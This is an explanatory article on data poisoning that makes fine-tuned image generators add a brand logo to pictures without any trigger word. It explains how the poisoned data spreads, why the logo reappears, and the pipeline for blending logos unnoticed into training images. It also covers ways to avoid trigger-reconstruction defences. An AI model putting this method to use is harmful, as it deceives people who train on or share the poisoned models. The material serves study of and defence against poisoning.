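# Trigger-Free Poisoning That Puts Brand Logos into AI-Generated Images

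## What trigger-free logo poisoning is and who could carry it out

A text-to-image model, or image generator, produces a picture from a written prompt. It learns to do this from a very large collection of captioned pictures. Many people then train an existing model a little further on a smaller collection they choose, often one that a stranger has put on a sharing site. Data poisoning means altering such a collection so that a model trained on it behaves as the person who altered it wants. In trigger-free logo poisoning, that person inserts a brand's logo inconspicuously into the pictures, and the trained model then adds the logo to images without being asked to. "Trigger-free" means that the prompt doesn't need a special word for the logo to appear.

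The central study is *Silent Branding Attack* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2025), presented at the computer vision conference CVPR. In its scenario, the owner of a company called Avengers wants people to see its new logo. An attacker takes an attractive, high-quality set of images, inserts the logo into some of them, and uploads the set to a data-sharing community. A user downloads it, notices nothing odd and trains a model on it. Later the user types "A photo of a backpack on a sunny hill" and gets that scene, but with the Avengers logo on the backpack. When the user shares the picture, the company gets exposure without buying advertising. The researchers point out that the same method could plant a hate symbol.

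### How an image generator learns

The generators in these experiments are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step, guided by the prompt. Training runs in the opposite direction. The training program takes a picture $x$ with its caption $y$, compresses the picture into a smaller array of numbers $z$, mixes in some noise, and has the model predict the noise. The quantity that training tries to make small is

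$$L = \mathbb{E}_{x,\epsilon,t}\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau(y)) \rVert_2^2, \qquad z_t = \alpha_t z + \sigma_t \epsilon .$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the noise added to the picture, and $t$ is a randomly chosen time step that sets the amount of noise. The coefficients $\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$ give the proportions of picture and noise in the mixture $z_t$. The caption converted into numbers is $\tau(y)$, and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the model's prediction of the noise, which depends on its adjustable weights $\theta$. So $L$ is the average squared error of the prediction over many pictures, noises and time steps. A model with a small error at every noise level can turn pure noise into a picture that fits the caption by repeatedly subtracting the noise it predicts.

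Fine-tuning is the same procedure applied to an existing model with a smaller dataset. DreamBooth, one fine-tuning method, teaches a model a particular subject from a handful of pictures captioned with an invented identifier and an ordinary noun. An optional loss term also trains the model on other members of the same class, so that a model taught one dog does not draw every dog as that dog. An attacker can use DreamBooth to teach a model a logo that was not in its training data.

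LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, reduces the computing resources needed for fine-tuning. It leaves an $m \times n$ weight matrix $W$ unchanged and trains two smaller matrices, $B$ ($m \times r$) and $A$ ($r \times n$), where $r$ is small. The adapted layer uses $W + \alpha BA$, and the user sets the strength $\alpha$, typically between 0 and 1. (This $\alpha$ is unrelated to the $\alpha_t$ above.) For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix and $r = 8$, LoRA trains 16,000 numbers instead of a million. *Customization under Fire* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the resulting files are usually 2 to 200 megabytes, small enough for people to trade LoRAs as add-ons and load several at once.

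### Poisoning with and without a trigger

Many attacks on image generators depend on a trigger, a word, phrase or pattern in the input that switches the planted behaviour on. *Backdoors in Conditional Diffusion* (2025) has the usual definition of such a backdoor: on clean inputs the model's output is indistinguishable from that of a healthy model, and when the trigger is present the model produces something of the attacker's choosing. (On Civitai, a site for sharing image models, "trigger word" also has a harmless meaning. It is the openly advertised word that activates a LoRA's style.)

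A trigger hides the planted behaviour from testers who don't know it, because they see the model behaving normally. This doesn't suit an advertiser, since someone who wants a picture of a backpack will not type a secret word first, and a logo that never appears gives the brand no exposure. Without a trigger, the logo can reach everyone who uses the model, including testers, so it has to look like a natural part of the picture. Dropping the trigger also helps the attacker against a class of defences described in a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US standards institute NIST (2025). These defences try to reconstruct the trigger from the model, generally assuming it is a fixed pattern, so they have nothing to reconstruct when there is no trigger.

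Jang and colleagues set four requirements for a realistic attack. The poisoned model has to make images as good as a clean model's. The method has to work for any logo, including one the original model doesn't know, as is probably the case for a new company's. The inserted logos have to be hard to notice when someone inspects the images one by one, which is a weaker requirement than being hard to notice in the set as a whole. Finally, the logo has to appear without a trigger.

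The original dataset $D$ consists of $N$ image-caption pairs $(x_i, y_i)$. A poisoning procedure $P$ inserts the logo $L$ into an image, giving $x'_i = P(x_i, L)$, and leaves the caption $y_i$ unchanged (here $L$ is the logo, no longer the training loss). The attacker publishes $D' = D \cup D_p$, where $D_p$ contains $M$ of these altered pairs. The attack succeeds if a detector finds the logo in images generated from any prompt (an aim, not a measured result), if $x'_i$ stays visually close to $x_i$, and if the model trained on $D'$ performs the user's intended task about as well as one trained on $D$.

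Trigger-free logo poisoning leaves captions unchanged, whereas most earlier poisoning attacks rewrite captions or alter only the image-caption pairs that contain certain words. Those earlier attacks might make a model draw cats when the prompt asks for a dog, and a mismatched caption can reveal the attack. A picture of a backpack with a small logo on it still matches the caption "a backpack". The caption doesn't mention the logo, but nearly all captions leave out some details.

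### What the attacker controls

The attacker controls only the training pictures. The user controls the weights, the training run and the prompts, and may download a different dataset.

In Jang and colleagues' experiments, though, the attacker supplies the whole fine-tuning set and can therefore choose the poisoning ratio, which is the share of training images that carry the logo. The ratios they tried start at about 25%. They tested two such sets, a large one of high-quality images for users who want a model that follows prompts better and one for users who want to imitate a particular artistic style.

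It is also possible, on a small scale, to slip images into the huge web crawls used to train the original models. Datasets such as LAION are lists of web addresses, and some of the domains on those lists have since expired, so whoever buys such a domain decides which picture the next downloader receives. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) estimates that $1,000 would have bought control of at least 0.05% of LAION-400M and at least 0.01% of the larger LAION-2B-en, which is more than 200,000 images in each case. For other kinds of poisoning, 0.01% is often enough. But the lowest ratio in the logo tests was 25%, which is 500 times the LAION-400M share and would be about 100 million pictures in that dataset. A much smaller share might be enough in a large training run, but the logo experiments give no reason to think so, and they don't show that a company could get its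 logo into a major commercial generator's images by scattering copies around the web.

The plausible attacker is therefore someone who can get other people to train on a curated dataset. The attacker needs modest computing power, some skill and a collection of images that people want.

### How datasets, models and add-ons circulate

Hugging Face hosts models and datasets of all kinds, while Civitai concentrates on image generation. Neither requires contributors to have any institutional standing. In *Exploiting Leaderboards for Large-Scale Distribution of Malicious Models*, Suri, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) counted 76,372 text-to-image models on Hugging Face in May 2025, with about 27.5 million downloads over the previous month. Some 62% of those models were derivatives, which are fine-tuned, compressed or otherwise adapted versions of another model. Derivatives drew only about 14% of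 the downloads, but that still amounts to 3.7 million downloads of models that someone had adapted. These counts don't show how many people fine-tune on a stranger's dataset, which is the number that matters most for the backpack scenario.

Add-ons are shared more actively. Chen and colleagues cite a figure of 868,069 LoRAs trained on Civitai per month, and the most popular ones get hundreds of thousands or even millions of downloads. Users choose them by preview images, descriptions and community ratings. The platforms check the previews with automated scans and human review and may look for simple re-uploads of popular models, but they lack tools for finding hidden functions in the weights. This helps triggered attacks most, because honest previews of a triggered model look clean. The maker of a trigger-free model would have to pick previews in which the logo did not appear.

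An attacker can also distribute a poisoned add-on instead of a poisoned dataset. Chen and colleagues built a poisoned LoRA that imitates a popular one, and proposed releasing such copies of paid LoRAs for free. In a pilot, benign-looking variants of popular LoRAs gained more than 100 downloads within 24 hours. Users then merge add-ons and upload the mixtures, which spreads the hidden behaviour without further work by the attacker. To test this, the researchers merged a LoRA that inserts phishing links with a harmless one. When the prompt contained the attacker's keyword and the style words of both add-ons, the links appeared in 97% of images with the two at equal strength, and in about 73% with the harmless one at one and a half times the strength. Another of their scenarios is covert brand placement, but it ties the logo to a trigger word such as "sportswear". A trigger-free logo might survive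 merging better or worse.

Chen and colleagues count the power to manipulate massive public datasets among the impractical assumptions of earlier attacks. This objection is fair for web crawls but weaker for the Silent Branding scenario, where the attacker only has to publish an appealing dataset and does not tamper with anyone else's data. The dataset route also helps an attacker avoid blame, because the person who trains and shares the branded model is honest and knows nothing about the logo. On either route, the attacker could dismiss the logo as a random artefact of generation, as Chen and colleagues note.

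Leaderboards, the public rankings many people use to choose a model, could extend the attack's reach further. Suri and colleagues fine-tuned a well-known open model, Stable Diffusion XL, so that the word "boy" in a prompt produced a Nike logo. No public benchmark leaderboard for image generators existed, so they assembled one to see where the model would rank. On CLIP score, an automatic measure of how well an image matches a text, the model moved from sixth place to fourth after poisoning, though it did somewhat worse on a measure of image quality. Other leaderboards rank models by votes on anonymous pairs of images. An attacker could submit a prompt containing "boy" and vote for the image with the Nike logo. In simulation, the logo identified the poisoned model without error. The researchers submitted nothing to a real leaderboard, so the claim that a high rank would lead to mass adoption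 is still inferred from how people behave with other models.

### Whether anyone has done it

A news search and a web search on 6 December 2026 found no documented case of anyone deliberately poisoning an image generator with a logo. Neither search included a separate check of AI incident databases.

Earlier real-world poisoning attacks targeted other kinds of systems. NIST lists Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which Twitter users corrupted within a day in 2016, large-scale attempts to mislead Gmail's spam filter, and doctored ransomware samples sent to the malware-scanning service VirusTotal. All three systems kept learning from public submissions. NIST considers poisoning difficult in practice because the attacker needs some control over training, but a person who fine-tunes on a downloaded dataset gives its creator much of that control. More recently, *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems*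 (AdNews, 2026) described a Reddit group with 46,000 followers devoted to feeding false information to language models. Misinformation groups of this kind once caused DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to report that Donald Trump had died of rabies. These efforts are deliberate, but they involve text and don't promote a product.

The nearest commercial parallel comes from Microsoft (2026). Over 60 days, its security researchers found that 31 companies, in fields from finance to food, had used 50 distinct hidden prompts to try to plant promotional instructions in the memory of AI assistants. The companies put the prompts behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. Clicking one opened an assistant with a prompt already filled in, which told it to summarise the page and to remember the company as a trusted source. The mechanism has little in common with logo poisoning, since it changes one user's saved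 memory and leaves the model's weights alone. Microsoft also counted attempts, whose effect varied between assistants and over time. All 31 companies were real businesses, and ready-made tools had reduced the work to installing a plugin. Hiding a logo in a dataset takes far more effort, which may be one reason no case has surfaced. Another may be that a stray logo in a generated picture looks like an accident.

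## Why a model reproduces a logo that no caption mentions

A model can add a logo to images without being asked because the training captions never mention it. Jang and colleagues first demonstrated this effect with a toy shaped like the poop emoji. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion XL on pictures of the toy in many places and styles, with captions that never described it. When they then gave the model plain prompts such as "a cozy campfire scene", the toy appeared in every picture. This was a simple demonstration of the most favourable case, since the toy recurred throughout the training pictures, and it did not measure how often the toy appeared over a large set of prompts.

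People who personalise image generators often run into a version of this problem. If someone uses DreamBooth on ten photos of a dog, all taken on the same red sofa, with captions that mention only the dog, the model may draw the sofa along with the dog because nothing in the captions separates the two. Jang and colleagues see the same effect when models overfit to a recurring background. In the DreamBooth example, the model can associate the sofa with the dog's invented identifier. The toy had no such word, so the model drew it for any prompt.

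### What the training objective predicts

Jang and colleagues don't derive how often a logo should appear, but the training loss implies an answer. The loss is an average squared error, and the guess that makes such an error smallest is the average of the possible answers, weighted by their probabilities. For a noisy picture $z_t$ with caption $y$, the best prediction of the noise is therefore

$$\epsilon^*(z_t,t,y) = q\,\mathbb{E}[\epsilon \mid z_t,y,\text{logo}] + (1-q)\,\mathbb{E}[\epsilon \mid z_t,y,\text{no logo}],$$

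where $q$ is the probability that the picture under the noise contains the logo, given the caption and what is still visible.

The model draws a picture over many steps. If it used only one, every picture would have a faint logo. At the start there is only noise, which gives no information about a logo, so $q$ equals the share of training pictures with that caption that carry one. As the noise comes off, chance details make some patch look slightly more or less like a logo. This raises or lowers $q$, and the next prediction pushes the picture further in the same direction. By the end, $q$ is close to 0 or 1. An ideal model therefore draws a clear logo in a share of its pictures equal to the starting value of $q$, and no logo in the others.

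That starting value depends on how often the logo accompanies captions like the prompt. For a word $w$ and a poisoning ratio $r$, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{logo}\mid w)=\frac{r\,P(w\mid\text{logo})}{r\,P(w\mid\text{logo})+(1-r)\,P(w\mid\text{no logo})}.$$

If $w$ is equally common in the captions of poisoned and clean pictures, the result is $r$. If $w$ occurs only with the logo, then $P(w\mid\text{no logo})=0$ and the result is 1, however small $r$ is. So an attacker who poisons a quarter of the pictures without favouring any caption words should get the logo in about a quarter of the output, whatever the prompt. One who puts the logo on every backpack and nowhere else should get it on nearly every backpack, even if backpacks make up only 1% of the dataset. Adding "with an Avengers logo" to the captions would defeat the purpose, because the model would learn to draw the logo only when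 the prompt mentions it.

The explanation so far assumes an ideal learner. *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Merger and Goldt, 2026) restates the known result that a model with unlimited capacity and perfect training, given a finite dataset, learns the training images themselves, each blurred by noise and all weighted equally. If a quarter of those images contain a logo, a quarter of the model's outputs will too. But such a model would only copy, while a useful generator produces new images. Whether a useful generator still matches the frequencies in its training data has to be tested by experiment.

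*Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that a model reproduces uncaptioned features about as often as they appear in its training data. The researchers trained diffusion models without captions on celebrity faces and on clothing, then used a classifier to measure how often each attribute appeared in real pictures and in 10,000 generated ones. For clear-cut attributes such as eyeglasses and hats, the frequency shifted by an average of only 0.71 percentage points on the faces and 0.98 on the clothing. Graded attributes such as "smiling" shifted more, by 3.25 and 4.73 points, partly because many pictures lie near the classifier's cut-off. A cleanly drawn logo is more like the clear-cut attributes than the graded ones. However, a smaller model shifted the frequencies more, and the researchers warn that the result may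 not extend beyond caption-free models and these two datasets.

### How the measured rates compare

Jang and colleagues tested the logo on prompts the model had not seen in training, averaging results over eight invented logos with 100 images each. The closest independent comparison is *DIAGNOSIS* (2023), which proposes a way for owners to find out whether someone has trained a model on their pictures. The owner slightly warps some pictures before publishing them, and a classifier later checks a suspect model's output for the same warp. In the test below, the researchers fine-tuned an early version of Stable Diffusion on Pokémon pictures whose captions gave no hint of the warp, then generated images for 50 prompts at each setting.

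| Share of training pictures altered | Generated images with the logo (Jang and colleagues, Midjourney set) | Generated images with the warp (*DIAGNOSIS*) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | – | 0% |
| 5% | – | 2% |
| 10% | – | 12% |
| 20% | – | 14% |
| 25% | 10.5% | – |
| 50% | 25.6% | 38% |
| 100% | 45.0% | 96% |

The warp follows the prediction fairly well. The largest gap is 12 points, at a ratio of 50%, and could be due to chance, since there are only 50 images. The logo rate also rises with the ratio, but it is only about half of what an ideal learner would produce (0.42, 0.51 and 0.45 times $r$).

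The evidence also supports the prediction about words. When only the captions of the warped pictures contained the meaningless word "tq", prompts with that word produced the warp 92% of the time at a poisoning ratio of 2% and every time at 5% or more. Jang and colleagues also needed far fewer poisoned pictures for logos linked to a word than for trigger-free ones.

The researchers also trained a second model on unfiltered images generated by a poisoned one. When about half of those images contained the logo, the result was comparable to training on a dataset with a 50% poisoning ratio, although the logos were different. This fits the idea that the effect depends on the share of training images containing the logo, regardless of how it got there.

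### Why the logo falls short

The most obvious explanation is limited training. Fine-tuning starts from a model that never draws the logo, so the rate starts at zero and has to climb towards $r$. Jang and colleagues measured the rate after 20 epochs, or passes through the training data. They also recorded the first-attack epoch, the first one after which at least one of four test images shows the logo. For a prompt about a backpack on a sunny hill, it averaged 28.0 at a ratio of 25%, 19.5 at 50% and 10.4 at 100%. At 25%, then, the logo typically first appeared on the backpack after epoch 20, when the rate had already been measured. One or two slow logos may have raised that average, but the rate at 25% was very probably still rising at epoch 20.

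The logo rates in the table could rise with the poisoning ratio because a higher ratio means more training on the logo in the same 20 epochs. Multiplying each first-attack epoch by its ratio gives 7.0, 9.8 and 10.4, so the logo first appeared after roughly similar numbers of poisoned pictures, assuming training sets of equal size. A higher ratio should also raise the level at which the rate settles. Training the 25% model for 80 epochs would separate these two effects, because it would then have trained on as many logos as the 100% model did in 20. If its rate levelled off near 25%, that would support the argument from the training objective, while a rise to 45% would count heavily against it. Jang and colleagues measured the Midjourney rates only at 20 epochs.

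Some scenes, such as the researchers' example of a snowfield, have no natural place for a logo. Such scenes can't lower the average by themselves if the test prompts resemble the training captions, because a model that draws fewer logos on snowfields has to draw more elsewhere to match the training data. But the test prompts may differ from those captions. Jang and colleagues dropped pictures in which the insertion kept failing and favoured visually complex ones when building the poisoned set. They describe no such selection for the test prompts, so some of these may call for scenes unlike any in that set. The prompts they list include a stop sign, a motorcycle and silver plates, but also an elephant and a slice of cake. Some of these are awkward places for a logo, but it seems unlikely that more than half are, as this explanation would require to account for the whole gap at a ratio of 100%.

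The warp fits any picture, and its rate reached 96% when every training picture had it. This is partial evidence that the logo's rate is limited by a lack of suitable places to put it. But a warp may also be easier to learn than a small, detailed emblem, and the two experiments used different models, datasets and detectors. Making an element less conspicuous can also lower its rate, even when it fits every picture. In another *DIAGNOSIS* test, halving the warp's strength reduced its rate from 96% to 76% with every training picture still altered.

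The detection program may also miss some logos. It compares parts of each image with reference pictures of the logo and counts a match above a similarity threshold. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss highly stylised logos and can also report logos that aren't there. Human judges agreed with it on 85% of the images it had flagged, but they did not look at the other images, so the number of misses is unknown. If the remaining 15% of detections are false, the 45.0% figure falls to about 38%. Limited training may also cause some misses, because a half-learned logo may come out too blurred to reach the threshold.

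Jang and colleagues' numbers directly support only one of these explanations, limited training, and that support is strongest at the 25% ratio. At 100%, the fine-tuning set had no clean pictures to dilute the logo, yet the detector found no logo in 55% of the images. The published data don't show how much of that 55% was due to unfinished learning, unsuitable scenes or logos the detector missed.

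### Elements that come out more often than they went in

A model can reproduce a mark more often than the mark appears in its training pictures. In *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls*, Pan, Yao and colleagues (2023) took a tenth of the training pictures from outside the garbage truck class, stamped a fixed patch on them and captioned them "A photo of a garbage truck". The ten classes were about equal in size, so about 47% of the pictures with that caption had the patch. A model that matched its training data perfectly would reproduce the patch at that rate. The fine-tuned model put it in 73.4% of the images it made for the caption, an effect the researchers call trigger amplification.

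Part of the explanation may be classifier-free guidance, a technique that makes generated images follow the prompt more closely. At each step the model makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, then exaggerates the difference. In this dataset the garbage-truck caption made the patch much more likely (47%, against about 9% over all pictures), so exaggerating the caption's effect adds patches. Pan and colleagues found more amplification at higher guidance, although the poisoning ratio mattered more. A trigger-free logo is equally common with and without any given prompt, so there is no difference to exaggerate. Guidance should therefore boost word-linked logos and leave trigger-free ones near $r$. It could also explain why Pan and colleagues saw amplification when the captions were correct, since attacks of that type usually mark pictures of a single class, and the caption then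 still predicts the patch.

More recent work supports the idea that models learn repeated parts, but it doesn't predict that Jang and colleagues' models would draw the logo too seldom. In *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples*, Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion models on strings of symbols from an artificial grammar. Even when every training string was unique, the models learned the common substrings first and for a while produced them too often. The researchers report the same behaviour in models trained on images. Removing duplicate pictures from a dataset therefore won't remove a logo that recurs in otherwise different pictures. As for the shortfall in Jang and colleagues' results, fine-tuning starts with a model that already draws unbranded backpacks, which may slow its learning of the logo. That can't fully explain the shortfall,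 because Pan and colleagues also fine-tuned an existing model and got too many patches. Their patch was simple and identical each time, whereas the logo changes its angle, size and style with the scene.

Researchers use the term local memorisation when a model reproduces one confined region in a picture that otherwise varies, which *TACO* (2026) contrasts with the copying of whole images. Di, Lu and colleagues (2025) report in *Demystifying Foreground-Background Memorization in Diffusion Models* that local memorisation is more widespread than older measures suggested. They found that two existing methods for making a model forget training images, switching off neurons and pruning them, failed to eliminate it, particularly in the foreground. If a planted logo behaves the same way, a user who discovers one can't count on these methods to remove it.

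Repetition isn't enough, however. In *Radioactive Watermarks in Diffusion and Autoregressive Image Generative Models*, Meintz, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) tested whether models trained on invisibly watermarked pictures pass the watermarks on. Diffusion models that work on compressed pictures, such as Stable Diffusion, did not. The watermark disappeared when the encoder compressed the picture or when noise was added and removed. It did carry over in models that work directly on pixels, which suggests that compression is the main obstacle. An attacker therefore can't rely on existing watermarking techniques to carry an invisible logo into a model that works on compressed pictures.

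## How a logo is blended into training images

A planted logo has to be visible in the training pictures because compression can destroy marks too faint to see. The attacker therefore has to make the logo look as though it had always been there. Jang and colleagues wrote a program that does this automatically. It takes a picture and some reference images of a logo, and returns the same picture with the logo on some object in the scene.

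### Why simpler methods fail

Jang and colleagues found that simply pasting the logo at a random spot on each picture made it stand out like a watermark, both in the training pictures and in what the trained model produced. A pasted logo faces the viewer squarely and keeps its own colours whether it lands on a sleeve or in the sky, and a model trained on such pictures learns to draw it that way. The model still learns the mark easily. The patch that Pan and colleagues stamped on their pictures was just as crude, and it appeared more often in the generated pictures than in the training pictures.

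Another approach changes the pixels by amounts too small to notice. The best-known example comes from Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Nightshade*. Artists use the tool to disrupt models that train on their work without permission. To corrupt the word "dog", the program takes a picture of a dog, $x$, and a picture of a cat, $x_a$, and looks for a small change $\delta$ that solves

$$\min_{\delta}\; D\big(F(x+\delta),\,F(x_a)\big)\quad\text{with the visible change kept below a limit.}$$

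Here $F$ is the part of an image generator that converts a picture into numbers, and $D$ measures the distance between two sets of these numbers. The altered picture still looks like a dog to a person, but $F$ converts it into numbers similar to those for a cat. After training on enough of these pictures with captions about dogs, a model generates cats when prompted for dogs.

Jang and colleagues object that methods of this kind push a model towards one fixed target image. In their example, the prompt "A dog playing in the pool" produced the same cat picture used as the target, with no pool. When they used many different cat pictures as targets, the poison either had little effect or badly damaged image quality. None of these results would help an advertiser, who needs the logo to appear in whatever scene the user asks for.

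This account of Nightshade is not quite fair, because Shan and colleagues pair each poisoned picture with a different target picture and report that the attack works. The fixed cat picture probably reflects how Jang and colleagues set up their comparison. A better reason to reject Nightshade for this purpose is that it replaces one thing with another in pictures associated with a particular word, whereas a logo has to be added to whatever the picture already shows.

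Noise is also easier to remove. *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi et al., 2025) describes a tool that learns from public examples to recognize such noise and remove it. The tool detected Nightshade pictures with 99.98% accuracy, according to the University of Cambridge. A visible logo contains no noise pattern for such a tool to find. It also doesn't depend on the internals of a particular model, because any model that learns from the picture learns from the logo too.

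### Teaching an editing model the logo

Jang and colleagues' program redraws part of each picture with an image generator, Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL). SDXL can't draw a logo it wasn't trained on, so the attacker must first teach it the logo with *DreamBooth* (Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2022), which needed only three to five pictures of an ordinary subject such as a pet. For each logo they invented, Jang and colleagues used 20 to 30 pictures of it on things like backpacks. They generated these pictures with another model, FLUX, from as little as a single image of the logo. For existing logos, such as those of Meta and NVIDIA, they used pictures of T-shirts, mugs and other merchandise. Pictures like these can teach the model how the logo bends and shades on a surface as well as what it looks like.

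There is some disagreement about whether DreamBooth is good enough for logos. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue in *LogoSticker* that it isn't. A generator can learn a particular dog from a few photos because it has already seen many dogs, but logos have little in common with each other. When the researchers mapped which parts of a picture the model associated with each word, the names of everyday objects matched the right regions and "logo" did not. The model was also poor at placing logos where they belong, and much worse at painting a pattern on an egg or a slice of toast than on a shirt. In a user study, logos from DreamBooth scored 3.21 for fidelity, compared with 4.46 for the researchers' own method.

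Jang and colleagues report that SDXL already understands a "logo" and what it means for one to be "pasted" on something, so they used no special technique. This finding and that of Zhu and colleagues can both be right, because Zhu and colleagues built on Stable Diffusion, an earlier model in the same family, and some of their logos contained intricate Chinese calligraphy. They also needed the model to draw an accurate logo in a new scene from a prompt alone. An attacker needs much less from the model, because they can discard bad attempts and repair the details later.

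Jang and colleagues left out DreamBooth's optional training on other members of the same class, since an attacker doesn't mind if every logo the editing model draws is the target logo. They instead trained the model on the pictures they were about to alter, so it could draw in the same style. This helped most with their second test set, a deck of old tarot cards whose style SDXL did not reproduce well.

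### Finding a natural place

Suppose the attacker wants to insert the Hugging Face logo, a yellow smiling face, into a black-and-white photograph of a woman at a café table with a large white cup in front of her.

The program first has to choose where to put the logo. Jang and colleagues tried asking GPT-4o, a language model that can also interpret images, but it often suggested reasonable-sounding places where SDXL then failed to draw the logo, such as an animal's fur. They had more success when they prompted SDXL to lightly redraw the whole picture with the logo in it, then used the place where the logo appeared.

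The light redrawing uses a technique from Meng, He and colleagues (2021), in *SDEdit*. It adds a limited amount of noise to a picture and then has a diffusion model remove it. The noise wipes out fine detail but leaves the large shapes, so the model fills in new detail around the old layout. With more noise, the result looks more realistic but resembles the original less. For one version of the method, the researchers proved that with probability at least $1-p$

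$$\lVert g-\hat g\rVert_2^2 \;\le\; \sigma^2\left(C\sigma^2 + d + 2\sqrt{-d\log p} - 2\log p\right).$$

Here $g$ is the original picture, $\hat g$ is the edited one, $\sigma^2$ is the amount of noise, and $d$ is the number of values in the picture. $C$ limits the size of the model's corrections. The whole right side is multiplied by $\sigma^2$, so an edit with little noise can't change the picture much.

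A single light edit often isn't enough to produce a logo, so the program repeats the edit, starting each time from the previous result. Suppose the first pass leaves a slightly darker ring on the café cup. The ring looks a little like a face, and the next pass, with the same prompt, is likely to strengthen the resemblance. The tablecloth and the window have no such mark, so after a few passes a face appears only on the cup.

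Where a logo appears depends on its design as well as on the scene. On one tarot card, the NVIDIA logo turned into a crown, while other logos appeared on the chair in the same picture.

The attacker can't publish this draft, because even light editing changes details across the whole image. In the café picture, the woman's features and the pattern of her coat would no longer match the original. The draft is useful for the logo's location, which the program extracts next.

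It does this with two existing models. OWLv2 finds objects that match a written description, so the query "logo" returns a set of boxes around anything in the draft that might be one. In the café these could include the face on the cup and a sign on the wall. DINOv2 then converts the contents of each box $b$ into a list of numbers $f(b)$, which the program compares with $n$ reference images of the logo, $r_1,\dots,r_n$:

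$$s(b)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{f(b)\cdot f(r_j)}{\lVert f(b)\rVert\,\lVert f(r_j)\rVert}.$$

Each term is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, and it equals 1 when they point the same way. If the average is above a threshold, the program accepts the box as the target logo.

Ruiz and colleagues explain why a model of this family suits the job by comparing the original DINO with CLIP, a model that learns from pictures and their captions. CLIP is not built to separate two objects that fit the same description, such as two different yellow clocks, while DINO's training encourages it to pick up what is unique about each object. Jang and colleagues still found that the Hugging Face logo often matched other round yellow shapes, so they added reference images of the logo in other styles, including black and white. These should also make it easier to recognise a grey face on a grey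 cup. If no box passes the test, the program makes another draft, and after repeated failures it skips the picture.

### Redrawing one spot

With the location known, the program goes back to the untouched photograph and regenerates only the part of the cup inside the box. This is inpainting, and the particular method is blended latent diffusion. *Latent* refers to the compressed array of numbers on which the model works. At each denoising step, as *Blended Latent Diffusion under Attention Control for Real-World Video Editing* (2024) explains, the method combines two versions of that array:

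$$z_{t-1} = m\odot z_{\text{fg}} + (1-m)\odot z_{\text{bg}}.$$

Here $z_{\text{fg}}$ is the model's newly denoised version, guided by the logo prompt, and $z_{\text{bg}}$ is the original photograph with noise added to match the current step. The mask $m$ is 1 inside the box and 0 outside, and $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. So the logo forms inside the box, while the woman, the table and the window still come from the original. The two parts may not fit together right after a step, but the next denoising step can smooth the join.

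This works badly for small boxes because the method doesn't direct the model to draw the logo inside the mask. The model may start a logo that runs over the edge, and the blending then cuts it off. Jang and colleagues therefore copy the face from the draft onto the original cup before inpainting. This is pasting again, but the generator has already drawn this logo for that cup, at a plausible size and angle. Inpainting then has to blend it in, which is easier than drawing it from nothing. The program repeats the step until the detector recognises the logo.

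The editing model learned a yellow face, and a logo's original colour can occasionally show up in black-and-white pictures. To prevent this, the program gives the original photograph to a style adapter, an add-on that makes a generator imitate the look of a reference picture. Earlier adapters tended to copy objects from the reference along with its look. In *InstantStyle*, Wang, Spinelli and colleagues (2024) tested the generator's layers one at a time and found that one block mainly controls colour, material and atmosphere, while another controls the layout. Feeding the reference into only these two blocks carries over the look without copying most of the objects. They designed the adapter for making new pictures, but it also works in editing, and Jang and colleagues use it for both the draft and the inpainting. In the café example, the face on the cup comes out in shades of grey.

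By this stage, the logo is in the right place and the right colours, but it is often distorted, and the eyes of the little face might be smeared. In *Perceptual Artifacts Localization for Image Synthesis Tasks*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2023) noticed that generators draw faces and hands better when these fill more of the frame. They suggest that this is because people are usually large and central in photographs, and because errors in large objects count for more in training. They therefore cropped the picture around the faulty area, inpainted the crop at a larger scale, and put it back. They needed a specially trained model to find the faulty areas, but an attacker already knows where the logo is and can restore the eyes with a light edit of the enlarged crop.

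This last pass, which would only add polish in ordinary retouching, affects whether the attack works because the user's model learns an unfamiliar logo from these pictures. If the eyes are smeared in the training pictures, they will probably be smeared in the generated ones.

The finished photograph goes into the dataset with its original caption, which mentions a woman in a café but not the logo. Researchers developed all the main components of this method for ordinary image work. *Automated Virtual Product Placement and Assessment in Images using Diffusion Models* (Alam, Sokhandan and Goodman, 2024) combines similar components in commercial product-placement software.

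### How much the pictures change

Jang and colleagues measured how much the poisoned images differ from their originals, and did the same for images with logos of similar size pasted at random. They used two datasets, one of images generated with Midjourney and one of tarot cards.

| Measure | Midjourney, blended | Midjourney, pasted | Tarot, blended | Tarot, pasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR (higher is closer) | 24.81 | 20.59 | 21.17 | 18.68 |
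| LPIPS (lower is closer) | 0.095 | 0.121 | 0.102 | 0.126 |
| CLIP image similarity (higher is closer) | 0.970 | 0.935 | 0.967 | 0.946 |
| Change in CLIP match with the caption (lower is better) | 0.008 | 0.015 | 0.008 | 0.010 |

PSNR, or peak signal-to-noise ratio, compares two pictures pixel by pixel. It is measured in decibels, and for pixel values from 0 to 255 it equals

$$\text{PSNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}},$$

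where MSE is the average squared difference between corresponding pixels. The scale is logarithmic, so the gap of 4.22 decibels on the Midjourney images means that pasting caused about 2.6 times as much squared error as blending. On the tarot cards it caused about 1.8 times as much.

These figures may understate the advantage of blending. Pasting leaves every pixel outside the logo unchanged, but inpainting in compressed form can slightly alter the rest of the picture, because compressing and restoring an image loses some information, as *High-Resolution Image Editing via Multi-Stage Blended Diffusion* (2022) describes. These changes lower blending's PSNR even though few people would see them.

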